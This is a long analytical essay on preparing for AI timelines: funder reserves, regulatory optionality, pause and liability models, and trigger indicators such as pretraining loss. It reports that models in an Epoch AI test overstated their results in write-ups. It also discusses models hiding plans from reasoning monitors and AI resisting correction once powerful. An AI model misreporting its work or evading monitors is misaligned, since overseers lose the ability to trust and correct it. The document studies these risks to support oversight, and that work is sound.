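The money will also take time to arrive. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs, and under the AI Futures Project's forecast the window could well have closed by then. A donor with cash today therefore faces less competition than they will in a year, and in the fast scenarios may be one of the few who can pay for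 anything in time.

Most of these fortunes will also rise and fall together. Anthropic's commitments lost about $12 billion in value between the first day of trading and the third. If AI shares collapsed before the window opened, safety work would lose many of its donors at once, and a foundation with other assets could pay for projects that nobody else could afford. This is a standard portfolio argument for holding part of a reserve outside AI. The counterargument is that AI shares should do best when AI progress is fastest, which may be when money is needed most.

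### How fast a donor can spend a reserve

A large fortune does not quickly turn into large grants. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it made about $41 million in grants that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. But OpenAI had restructured only that October, so the foundation had little time to use its new stake. Smaller funders can also be slow. Some people in the field complain that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, which would take up at least half of a six-month window.

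Suppose a foundation gives away $50 million a month when the window opens and can double that rate every three months without a serious loss of quality. The table shows how much it could spend in total if it started at that rate or at twice that rate.

| Time available | Starting at $50 million a month | Starting at $100 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.45 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 12 months | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
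| 18 months | $9.45 billion | $18.9 billion |

If the foundation holds $10 billion and the window lasts a year, it will spend $2.25 billion and still have $7.75 billion when the window closes. Recognising the window three months late would cut that spending to $1.05 billion, because the lost months come at the end, when the foundation would be spending fastest.

The chance of using each additional dollar therefore falls as the reserve grows. Lifland's December 2025 estimates give a 70% chance that the window lasts more than a year, so the foundation has about a 70% chance of spending the first $2.25 billion in full and a lower chance of spending any dollar beyond it. If savings will triple by the time the window opens and a dollar then is half as effective as one today, saving a dollar is worthwhile only if the chance of using it is above two thirds. The foundation should then hold back only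 a little more than it could spend in a year, or about $2.25 billion in the window ($750 million today).

AI labour could relax this limit, unless AI does research well but judges grants badly, as Cotra worried it might. The foundation can test AI's judgment of grants before the window by giving AI systems a growing share of its grant decisions and comparing the results with those of its staff.

Doubling the starting rate puts the foundation three months ahead in every row of the table. In a one-year window, the foundation could then spend another $2.25 billion, if it had the money and found projects of the same quality. The higher rate would cost an extra $50 million a month until the window opens, but that money would fund safety work and organisations that can take larger grants later.

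## Preparing the power to regulate or slow AI development later

Expertise and legal authority take years to build, so a government has to start building them before it knows whether it will need them. The same is true of the power to slow AI development, which could lengthen the window and give every other preparation more time.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the information channels, expertise and legal authority they would need to regulate well later. This strategy amounts to buying an option. The premium is mostly public money, and a government exercises the option by regulating.

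The argument has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

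The uncertainty is a reason not to write detailed rules yet. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American home-taping law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its best reasoning system. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to regulators, because an agency can update them much faster than a legislature can.

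Their first concrete measures are about information. AI companies would publish what they can without harming their business, and report more sensitive facts to a government office. Independent auditors would later check both kinds of disclosure. A federal law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law. The burden on companies could be very light. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

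Other measures would build government capacity. The United States would give its AI testing centre, CAISI, a basis in law and more money, since the British equivalent has roughly ten times the funding. Governments would hire more experts than current rules require, and could keep a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They would also set security standards for AI laboratories, because a government can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has stolen.

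Some options already exist, and governments only have to avoid destroying them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if the ban had passed, Congress probably would not have reversed it or replaced the state laws with federal ones. Winter and Bullock think Congress should override state laws only after deciding what federal policy should be.

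### Unused powers, abuse and delay

If AI progress stalls, most of this spending will have been unnecessary. Winter and Bullock accept that, but argue that the stakes are high enough to justify a measure even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted. This is a good reason to prefer a cheap measure to nothing, but it doesn't help a government choose between measures, which it has to do because legislators have limited time and political capital, however much money they have. Sarma and colleagues also pointed out that similar reasoning could justify almost any precaution.

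Another objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock can't rule this out, but they reply that elected bodies can supervise the agencies and that reporting rules and testing centres are hard to abuse. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because of the danger of concentrated power. Their example is a dispute in which the US Department of War threatened to cut Anthropic out of defence supply chains. They think the government was punishing the company for its position in a contract negotiation, but a government might need the same power in a real emergency.

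Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies may also benefit. If the public suddenly demands regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently and precisely. A reader replied that the strategy needs expert, independent agencies, and that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees much of the technology industry.

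Leaving out emergency powers makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the option weaker. Most of the listed measures would help a government recognise and understand a danger, but would not give it the authority to stop a training run. The government would still need a new law or an existing emergency power to do that, in a window that might last only a year.

Governments could also build these powers too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Winter and Bullock recommend starting now, but whether that is soon enough depends on the forecast. At the rate derived from Ord's forecast, a capacity that takes three years to build has an 83% chance of being ready before the window opens, but at the November rate of 0.6 a year, the chance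 is 17%. A reporting rule that takes six months has a 97% chance at the first rate and 74% at the second. A government that takes the faster forecast seriously should therefore begin with reporting rules and a reserve corps, and borrow experts while it trains its own.

### Slowing development as an option

Safety work takes time even when AI does most of it. The forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues on this basis against relying on automated research alone, because developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe. A laboratory or government that can slow development has an option to lengthen the window.

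Amodei called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up, and must use the extra time well, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer. He suggested that slowing down could provide a year or two for work on alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

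*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly since Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. The essay also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A voluntary delay shows that a company can slow down at least once, but it doesn't oblige the company to do so again or its rivals to slow down too.

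### How much safety a delay can buy

A delay is useful only if safety researchers use the time to improve protection, and nobody has measured how well they do that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this.

The model covers the period from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At full speed, a laboratory devotes 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger comes from running the current AI system, and grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The rest comes from training a stronger system, and does not depend on speed.

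The regulator promises to keep the industry-wide hazard of catastrophe at or below about 4.9% a month. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival take the lead.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by exp(−*S*). Each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, therefore halves the hazard. The minimum time for keeping both promises follows in four steps:

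1. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of research productivity. The total is 17.2 months before rounding.
3. Development may take at most 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
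4. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the central estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a minimum because it leaves no compute for developing the final model. Gan then describes a policy that does develop it, called "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the laboratory stops capability research, serves no customers and puts all its compute into safety. Its compute quadruples in that time. It then repeats the original path of development exactly a year late. Capability research needs the same amount of compute as before, but that is now an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves seven eighths available for safety.

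Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. This threshold is above 57% mainly because training at full pace doubles the final model's hazard, so the laboratory has to halve the hazard one more time. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

The table compares versions of the policy. Productivity is relative to the central estimate, and the losses are shares of the value customers would have received over five years.

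| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% at 1 |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% at 1 |

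The safest version would be very hard to carry out, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% because most of the five-year value comes later, when the laboratory has far more compute and better models. A company with investors and debts might not survive until then without public money.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises. A regulator that can rule out research productivity below the central estimate can choose the version with a 4.1% loss instead of the one with a 13% loss. At the central estimate, the version with the smaller loss leaves a risk of 8%, compared with 2% for the other, but a regulator without the evidence doesn't have the choice. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger, and how well the results carry over to stronger models, is therefore itself a form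 of preparation.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a milder policy that diverts compute from customers to safety work and delays no milestone. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and most of the safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. A government could use this policy even if it had no lead over a rival.

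### Which inputs are judgments

Five inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three leading companies, the year a rival would need to catch up, and an estimate that outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk would cut the total risk to about 40%. Gan chose several others for illustration, including how compute is divided at full speed and how quickly returns to safety research diminish.

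Gan's central estimate of productivity also assumes that the fall from 75% to 40% was the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan calculated how productive safety research would have to be to cause that fall, and found that a month of work at the usual share would remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The low risks in the table therefore partly reflect the AI Futures Project's belief that regulation would work, and aren't independent evidence for it.

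The minimum productivity is less sensitive to some of these judgments. Other forecasters put the risk far below 75%, but the 57% and 69% stay the same because Gan's ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. They would change if early safety work became obsolete. In a version where all the danger comes from running models, learn-then-replay needs more than the central productivity if half of the knowledge is lost along the way. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys, that its compute keeps growing during the pause, and that regulators can measure the hazard.

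Slowing down can make things worse if the safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a permanent limit on capability research only prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. In the scenario, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points when safety research is useless. The case for pacing therefore depends on Amodei's condition that companies use the time well.

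### When a pause is worth most

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also weighs safety progress against the harm of delay, but measures that harm in human lives. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and Bostrom assumes that medicine could extend this to about 1,400 years with it. Some people who could have been saved would therefore die during each year of delay.

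In a simple version, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The best delay in years is

ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it removes 50% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years, and if it removes 90%, it is 1.3 years. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, while very fast progress finishes the job early.

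Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system under restrictions and use it in their work, so Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A pause is therefore most valuable just after a laboratory has a system capable of AGI and before it deploys the system widely. In many of the scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can even be worth developing such a system sooner.

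In Gan's scenario, the best time for a laboratory to move its capability compute to safety for 12 months is at the start, when this pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause leaves more of the development unprotected. By month 16 or 17 of the 18 months, a pause would raise the risk, because keeping such an advanced model running is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

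Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly because their assumptions differ. Bostrom expects research to become much more productive once it can be done on the real system, while Gan's main scenario holds productivity constant. Only Gan includes a steep rise in the danger of holding an advanced model. When Gan lets productivity triple over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge fade, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine, but the risk is still 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The case for a late pause is much stronger if Bostrom's windfall is large and laboratories can contain the system while they study it.

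Amodei's proposal would slow companies down now, when AI already does a lot of the research, rather than waiting for that stage. This gives some protection against missing the best moment, but a leading laboratory that slows down alone uses up its head start and can't use it again later.

Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company has fewer side effects than a government ban, because it ends when a rival catches up. But leads are now a few months at most. A government could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that it becomes permanent or pushes the work into military programmes. An international ban could stop rivals from continuing, though some might cheat. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help.

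Test results are a better basis for ending a pause than a set date. Bostrom models a decision-maker who starts out unsure how dangerous an AI system is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the result by identifying very dangerous systems.

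Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would give more weight to avoiding extinction and could accept a much longer delay. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

### Why rivals give up the option to wait

Bostrom and Gan mostly study a single decision-maker. In a race, a developer that waits may lose everything to its rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, models two rivals that can each deploy AGI or hold back. The chance that the system is safe after *τ* years of safety research is

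π = 1 − exp(−λ × *τ*)

where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, for example, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 78% after three. Each additional year helps less than the one before.

Suppose a safe system is worth *V* to whoever deploys first, and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each rival *D*. The first to deploy can expect

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

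and the other can expect −(1 − π)*D*. Both bear the same risk of catastrophe, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. A rival will deploy whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

In an invented case, the system is worth 50 if safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each firm 200, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A firm can expect −10 (40 − 40 − 10) if it deploys and −40 if its rival deploys instead. Each firm therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did.

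The firms in this example will race for any system worth more than 12.5. Deploying the system is worthwhile for the firm that deploys it only above 62.5, and for the two firms combined only above 112.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe widens this region without making the firms more cautious. If each firm lost 2,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200, they would still race for any system worth more than 12.5, but the upper end of the region would rise to 512.5.

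Firms that trust their own safety work more than their rival's are even harder to stop. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's has a 70% chance. Each firm then believes that deploying first lowers the risk for everyone by ten percentage points, which is worth 20 to it. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a system that was otherwise worth nothing.

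These results assume that if one firm holds back, the other will certainly deploy at once. Without that assumption, waiting regains some value. In the example, a firm that holds back has an expected loss of 40 multiplied by the probability that its rival deploys, while a firm that deploys has an expected loss of 10. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the probability is below 25%. Verification matters because the leader can wait if inspectors show that its rival is years from AGI. Tan warns that inspection could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, since a rival that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

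### The liability that would restore waiting

A regulator can break the symmetry by charging only the firm that deploys an unsafe system. Tan finds that a liability of 2*D*, twice what a catastrophe would cost each rival, makes the firm behave as if it cared about both rivals' losses. If the firm has a 20% chance of having to pay, this liability, which is 400 in the example, raises the lowest value at which it would deploy from 12.5 to 112.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two firms together. A liability of 200 would raise it to 62.5, the top of the suicide region.

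A court could not collect this money after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Tan therefore proposes that firms deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit could be smaller than the amount given by Tan's formula, under which a firm pays only if its system is unsafe. A firm that deploys without a certificate would lose the deposit for certain, and in the example, a certain loss of 80 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 400.

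Even so, no company or state could deposit a sum based on the cost of human extinction. Tan accepts this but argues that smaller deposits still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. Deposits also work only if the certificate is reliable, which is another reason for governments to build testing expertise early.

The other approach is to leave the loser better off. If the winner had to share the benefits, each rival would have less reason to rush. In the example, raising the trigger to 112.5 would require guaranteeing the loser 44% of the system's value. An early agreement between the United States and China, of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, would be one way to provide that guarantee.

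### Harms that appear only in use

Laboratories can measure some of a technology's dangers before release, but others depend on how millions of people use a system, how criminals adapt it or how several systems interact. A regulator that delays all use also delays learning about these harms. Bostrom similarly argues that a pause can deprive society of the chance to adapt to weaker AI before stronger AI arrives.

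Gan summarises economists' differing conclusions about how fast adoption should be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time. Gans (2025) (not the Li Gan of the compute model) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption. The best pace depends largely on whether people can undo the harm once they discover it.

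Suppose 100 regions could use an AI system for five years. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and brings each region a benefit of 10 a year, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and causes each region a loss of 20 a year. The only way to find out which is to use it for a year. The table gives the expected total for two ways of introducing it.

| Introduction | Harm stops when use stops | Harm continues for all five years |
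|---|---|---|
| All 100 regions at once | 2,900 | 500 |
| Five regions first, the rest a year later if safe | 2,805 | 2,685 |

If regions can stop the harm by withdrawing the system, immediate adoption is slightly better than a trial, because a trial delays the benefits elsewhere. If the harm can't be undone, the trial is more than five times as good. Waiting without using the system anywhere is worth nothing in either case, since nobody learns anything.

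A trial is less useful if the harm appears only at large scale, or if an AI system behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction. The first clear evidence of a loss of control could be the catastrophe itself. Information about that danger therefore has to come from tests before deployment, rather than from use as it does for other products.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that doesn't know whether a firm will learn about the dangers by using the technology or by waiting. They find that a speed limit that changes with the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee. A government needs to receive that evidence to run such a limit, and reporting rules are meant to provide it.

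Competition can keep firms from acting on the evidence even when it arrives. Tan expects that a limited disaster, often called a "warning shot", would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. If such a disaster convinced both firms in the earlier example that their systems had only a 50% chance of being safe, the lowest value at which they would deploy would rise from 12.5 to 20. Both would still race, because the prize is worth 50.

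## Setting triggers and keeping reserves usable

Even with good evidence, a government, laboratory or foundation can lose months deciding what to do. A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. It lets people have the argument about whether to act before the window opens instead of during it. But a trigger achieves nothing if it goes off too late or if the reserve behind it no longer works.

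### Planning with sell-by dates

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for setting triggers under deep uncertainty. Planners first set measurable targets, then test each possible action in many scenarios to find its tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets those targets. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date". This date varies between scenarios, and a rough estimate is enough, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

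When one action stops working, another has to replace it. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like lines on a metro map, choose a preferred route and take the first steps. They also list the facts they will track, called signposts, and the value of each that will trigger the next action.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods. Their targets were no floods for a century and water shortages no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that the existing plan would meet these targets for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, which would also store more water, or use very large pumps to hold it at its present level. Choosing the pumps early to prevent floods would rule out the extra storage, which might be needed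 later for droughts.

The next action also takes time to approve and build. The latest safe date to start work on it is therefore

earliest sell-by date − lead time − time needed to decide

Given the sell-by dates above, a replacement that takes three years to approve and 15 to build has to start by year 22. A planner who used the average date would start in year 32, too late in the worst scenarios.

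The Dutch example was heavily simplified, and it is evidence that planners can apply the method, not that the method leads to better results.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that protects London from storm tides. In 2012 England's Environment Agency published an early plan of this kind for the barrier and the walls along the river. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes to the plan's deadlines since then.

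| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or improvement working | 2070 | 2070 |

According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), sea levels had risen about as fast as the planners expected, so the 2070 date stayed the same. But operators were having to close the barrier more often. Higher walls upstream would let them leave it open in more tides, so the planners made the deadline for raising those walls 15 years earlier.

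The agency moved the decision about the barrier for a different reason. The sea-level forecast had held up well, but the agency concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed, so it now leaves 30 years between the decision and the finished work instead of 20. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to 10–15. Those walls still have to be ready by 2040, so planning now has to begin between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035.

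The Environment Agency once favoured two of the options for the barrier, but its review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer. It will therefore keep them all open until the decision and reassess them by 2030. Keeping them open costs money, since land must be secured for future defences. *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* includes this in the £16.2 billion it gives as the cost of the whole plan to 2100.

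The barrier's sell-by date is still open to dispute. One person interviewed for *Before the flood*, an article about the barrier's future, was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency cut the number of closures and raised the walls. Both dates are at least ten years before the plan expects a replacement.

### How far ahead to set an AI trigger

Sea level rises slowly, and anyone can measure it with a tide gauge. But AI progress can speed up within the lead time of the next action, so a trigger based on the old trend may go off far too late.

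OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows how large the error can be. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss, expressed as log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models since 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

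OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Suppose a security upgrade takes one year, and a laboratory wants it finished by the time the loss reaches 0.70. On the old trend, the laboratory should start at 0.722. But if the loss then falls at the new rate, it will reach 0.70 in about seven weeks. To get a full year at the new rate, the laboratory would have to start at 0.856. OpenAI's models have already gone below 0.8, so they would have passed that trigger some time ago.

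A trigger should therefore be based on the fastest plausible change during the lead time, just as the flood planners should use the earliest sell-by date. It will then go off earlier and more often, so the action it sets off needs to be tolerable even when taken by mistake.

Some triggers do not need a forecast of AI progress. The next table applies the method to three ordinary safety measures, with invented lead times and thresholds.

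| Present measure | Stops working when | Next measure | Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the code that AI writes | AI writes more than they can read | Automated checks, with staff reviewing the warnings | 6 months | Staff read less than half of new code |
| A monitor reads the model's written reasoning | Models can hide their plans from it | Strict limits on what the model can access | 9 months | A model evades the monitor in 2% of tests |
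| A foundation reviews each grant by hand | Good projects expire before they get an answer | Budgets that named staff can spend alone | 4 months | Decisions take more than 30 days on average |

Each organisation can observe these things for itself, without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

### Which measurements can serve as triggers

Pretraining loss is attractive as a trigger because a company can measure it the same way for every new model. Pachocki proposed attaching an action to such a trigger. Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

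However, outsiders would see it late. The loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the public found out in November, because OpenAI chose to publish. If a one-year window had opened in February, a foundation that waited for this news would have had three months left.

The cause of the change is also uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the research from those years then produced gains all at once. If so, much of the fall reflects OpenAI catching up and should slow down. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

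Broader measures of ability show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, which can improve test scores with little change in loss.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3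 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three and scores 137. A trigger based on loss alone could therefore have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a trigger based on loss would miss. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, about half of their progress could happen without changing the loss.

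Companies could also manipulate the measured loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as a start, preferably with a limit on unused research progress, which a company could otherwise save up and apply all at once.

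Kaplan would add three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a safety planner needs to know, and the evasion test applies directly to the monitor in the table above. But a company can calculate the capability score only after training, when its staff may already be using the model to build the next one. Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would give people time to act on the results.

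Only the company can make most of these measurements, since its best models may be internal. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside companies to check the measurements. A foundation that wants to use such a trigger should get a written promise of access, because publishing once does not oblige a company to publish again.

Outsiders can run their own tests on released models. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group which studies AI trends, reported one such test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a person had to check them.

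This is the most direct of the three indicators because it measures whether AI can do the research that would shorten the window. But the test is hard to repeat. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so each new generation needs an unpublished problem. The test also doesn't cover the best internal models. And a model that can't invent a good method alone may still greatly speed up the people who can, so a low score is weak evidence that the window is still closed.

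### A trigger with false alarms

Even a clear change in a trend can have an innocent explanation. METR, for example, estimates that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's research acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, when they adopted the same kind of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because METR was allowed to share almost none of the relevant data, as *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out.

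Suppose a foundation checks an indicator every three months. If the window has opened since the last check, the alarm goes off 80% of the time. If it hasn't, the alarm still goes off 10% of the time. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the indicator, that the window has opened since the last check. By Bayes' rule, the chance after an alarm is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*))

The foundation might also wait for a second alarm from a different indicator. If the two err independently, a second false alarm is just as unlikely as the first. But the two false alarms may share a cause, such as one company's unusual year. The last column of the table assumes that a second alarm follows the first in 90% of real cases and 60% of false ones.

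| Forecast (hazard rate of opening) | Before any alarm | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 (0.064) | 2% | 11% | 51% | 16% |
| Lifland, August 2026 (0.20) | 5% | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 (0.6) | 14% | 56% | 91% | 66% |

Whether the foundation should act depends on what a mistake would cost. It should act if the chance that the window is open is greater than

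cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + gain from acting in time)

Calling staff back from other projects might lose 1 unit of value if the alarm is false and gain 9 if it is real, so a 10% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify it. Spending half the reserve might lose 40 units or gain 60, so it requires a 40% chance.

A foundation that accepts Ord's forecast should therefore call its staff back after one alarm and spend half the reserve only after two independent alarms. If it accepts the November forecast instead, it should call staff back before any alarm and spend half the reserve after the first. Two alarms with a shared cause are much weaker evidence than they appear, and under Lifland's August forecast they fall just short of justifying spending half the reserve.

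Waiting for two alarms instead of one raises the chance of missing a real opening at the first check from 20% to 36% if the indicators are independent, or to 28% if they share a cause. But it also reduces false alarms. Over three years of quarterly checks, one indicator with a 10% false-alarm rate per check has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two independent alarms reduces that to 11%. If the foundation relies on a single indicator, it should expect a false alarm and decide beforehand how to stand down, or its staff may ignore the next alarm.

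No indicator available today is as reliable as Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm. In the earlier two-plan example, misreading a quarter of windows was enough to make staying flexible worse than following a fixed plan.

### If the evidence comes too late

Ord warns that uncertainty about timing may not resolve until events are under way, which is a serious objection to relying on triggers. The loss record supports this warning. The change began in February, and ten months later specialists with the same data still disagreed about what it was.

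But people can act on a trigger while the uncertainty remains. In the example, calling staff back is worthwhile at a probability of 10%. A laboratory can also find that a model can evade its monitor without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. The warning counts most against a plan that waits for agreement about dates before doing anything expensive.

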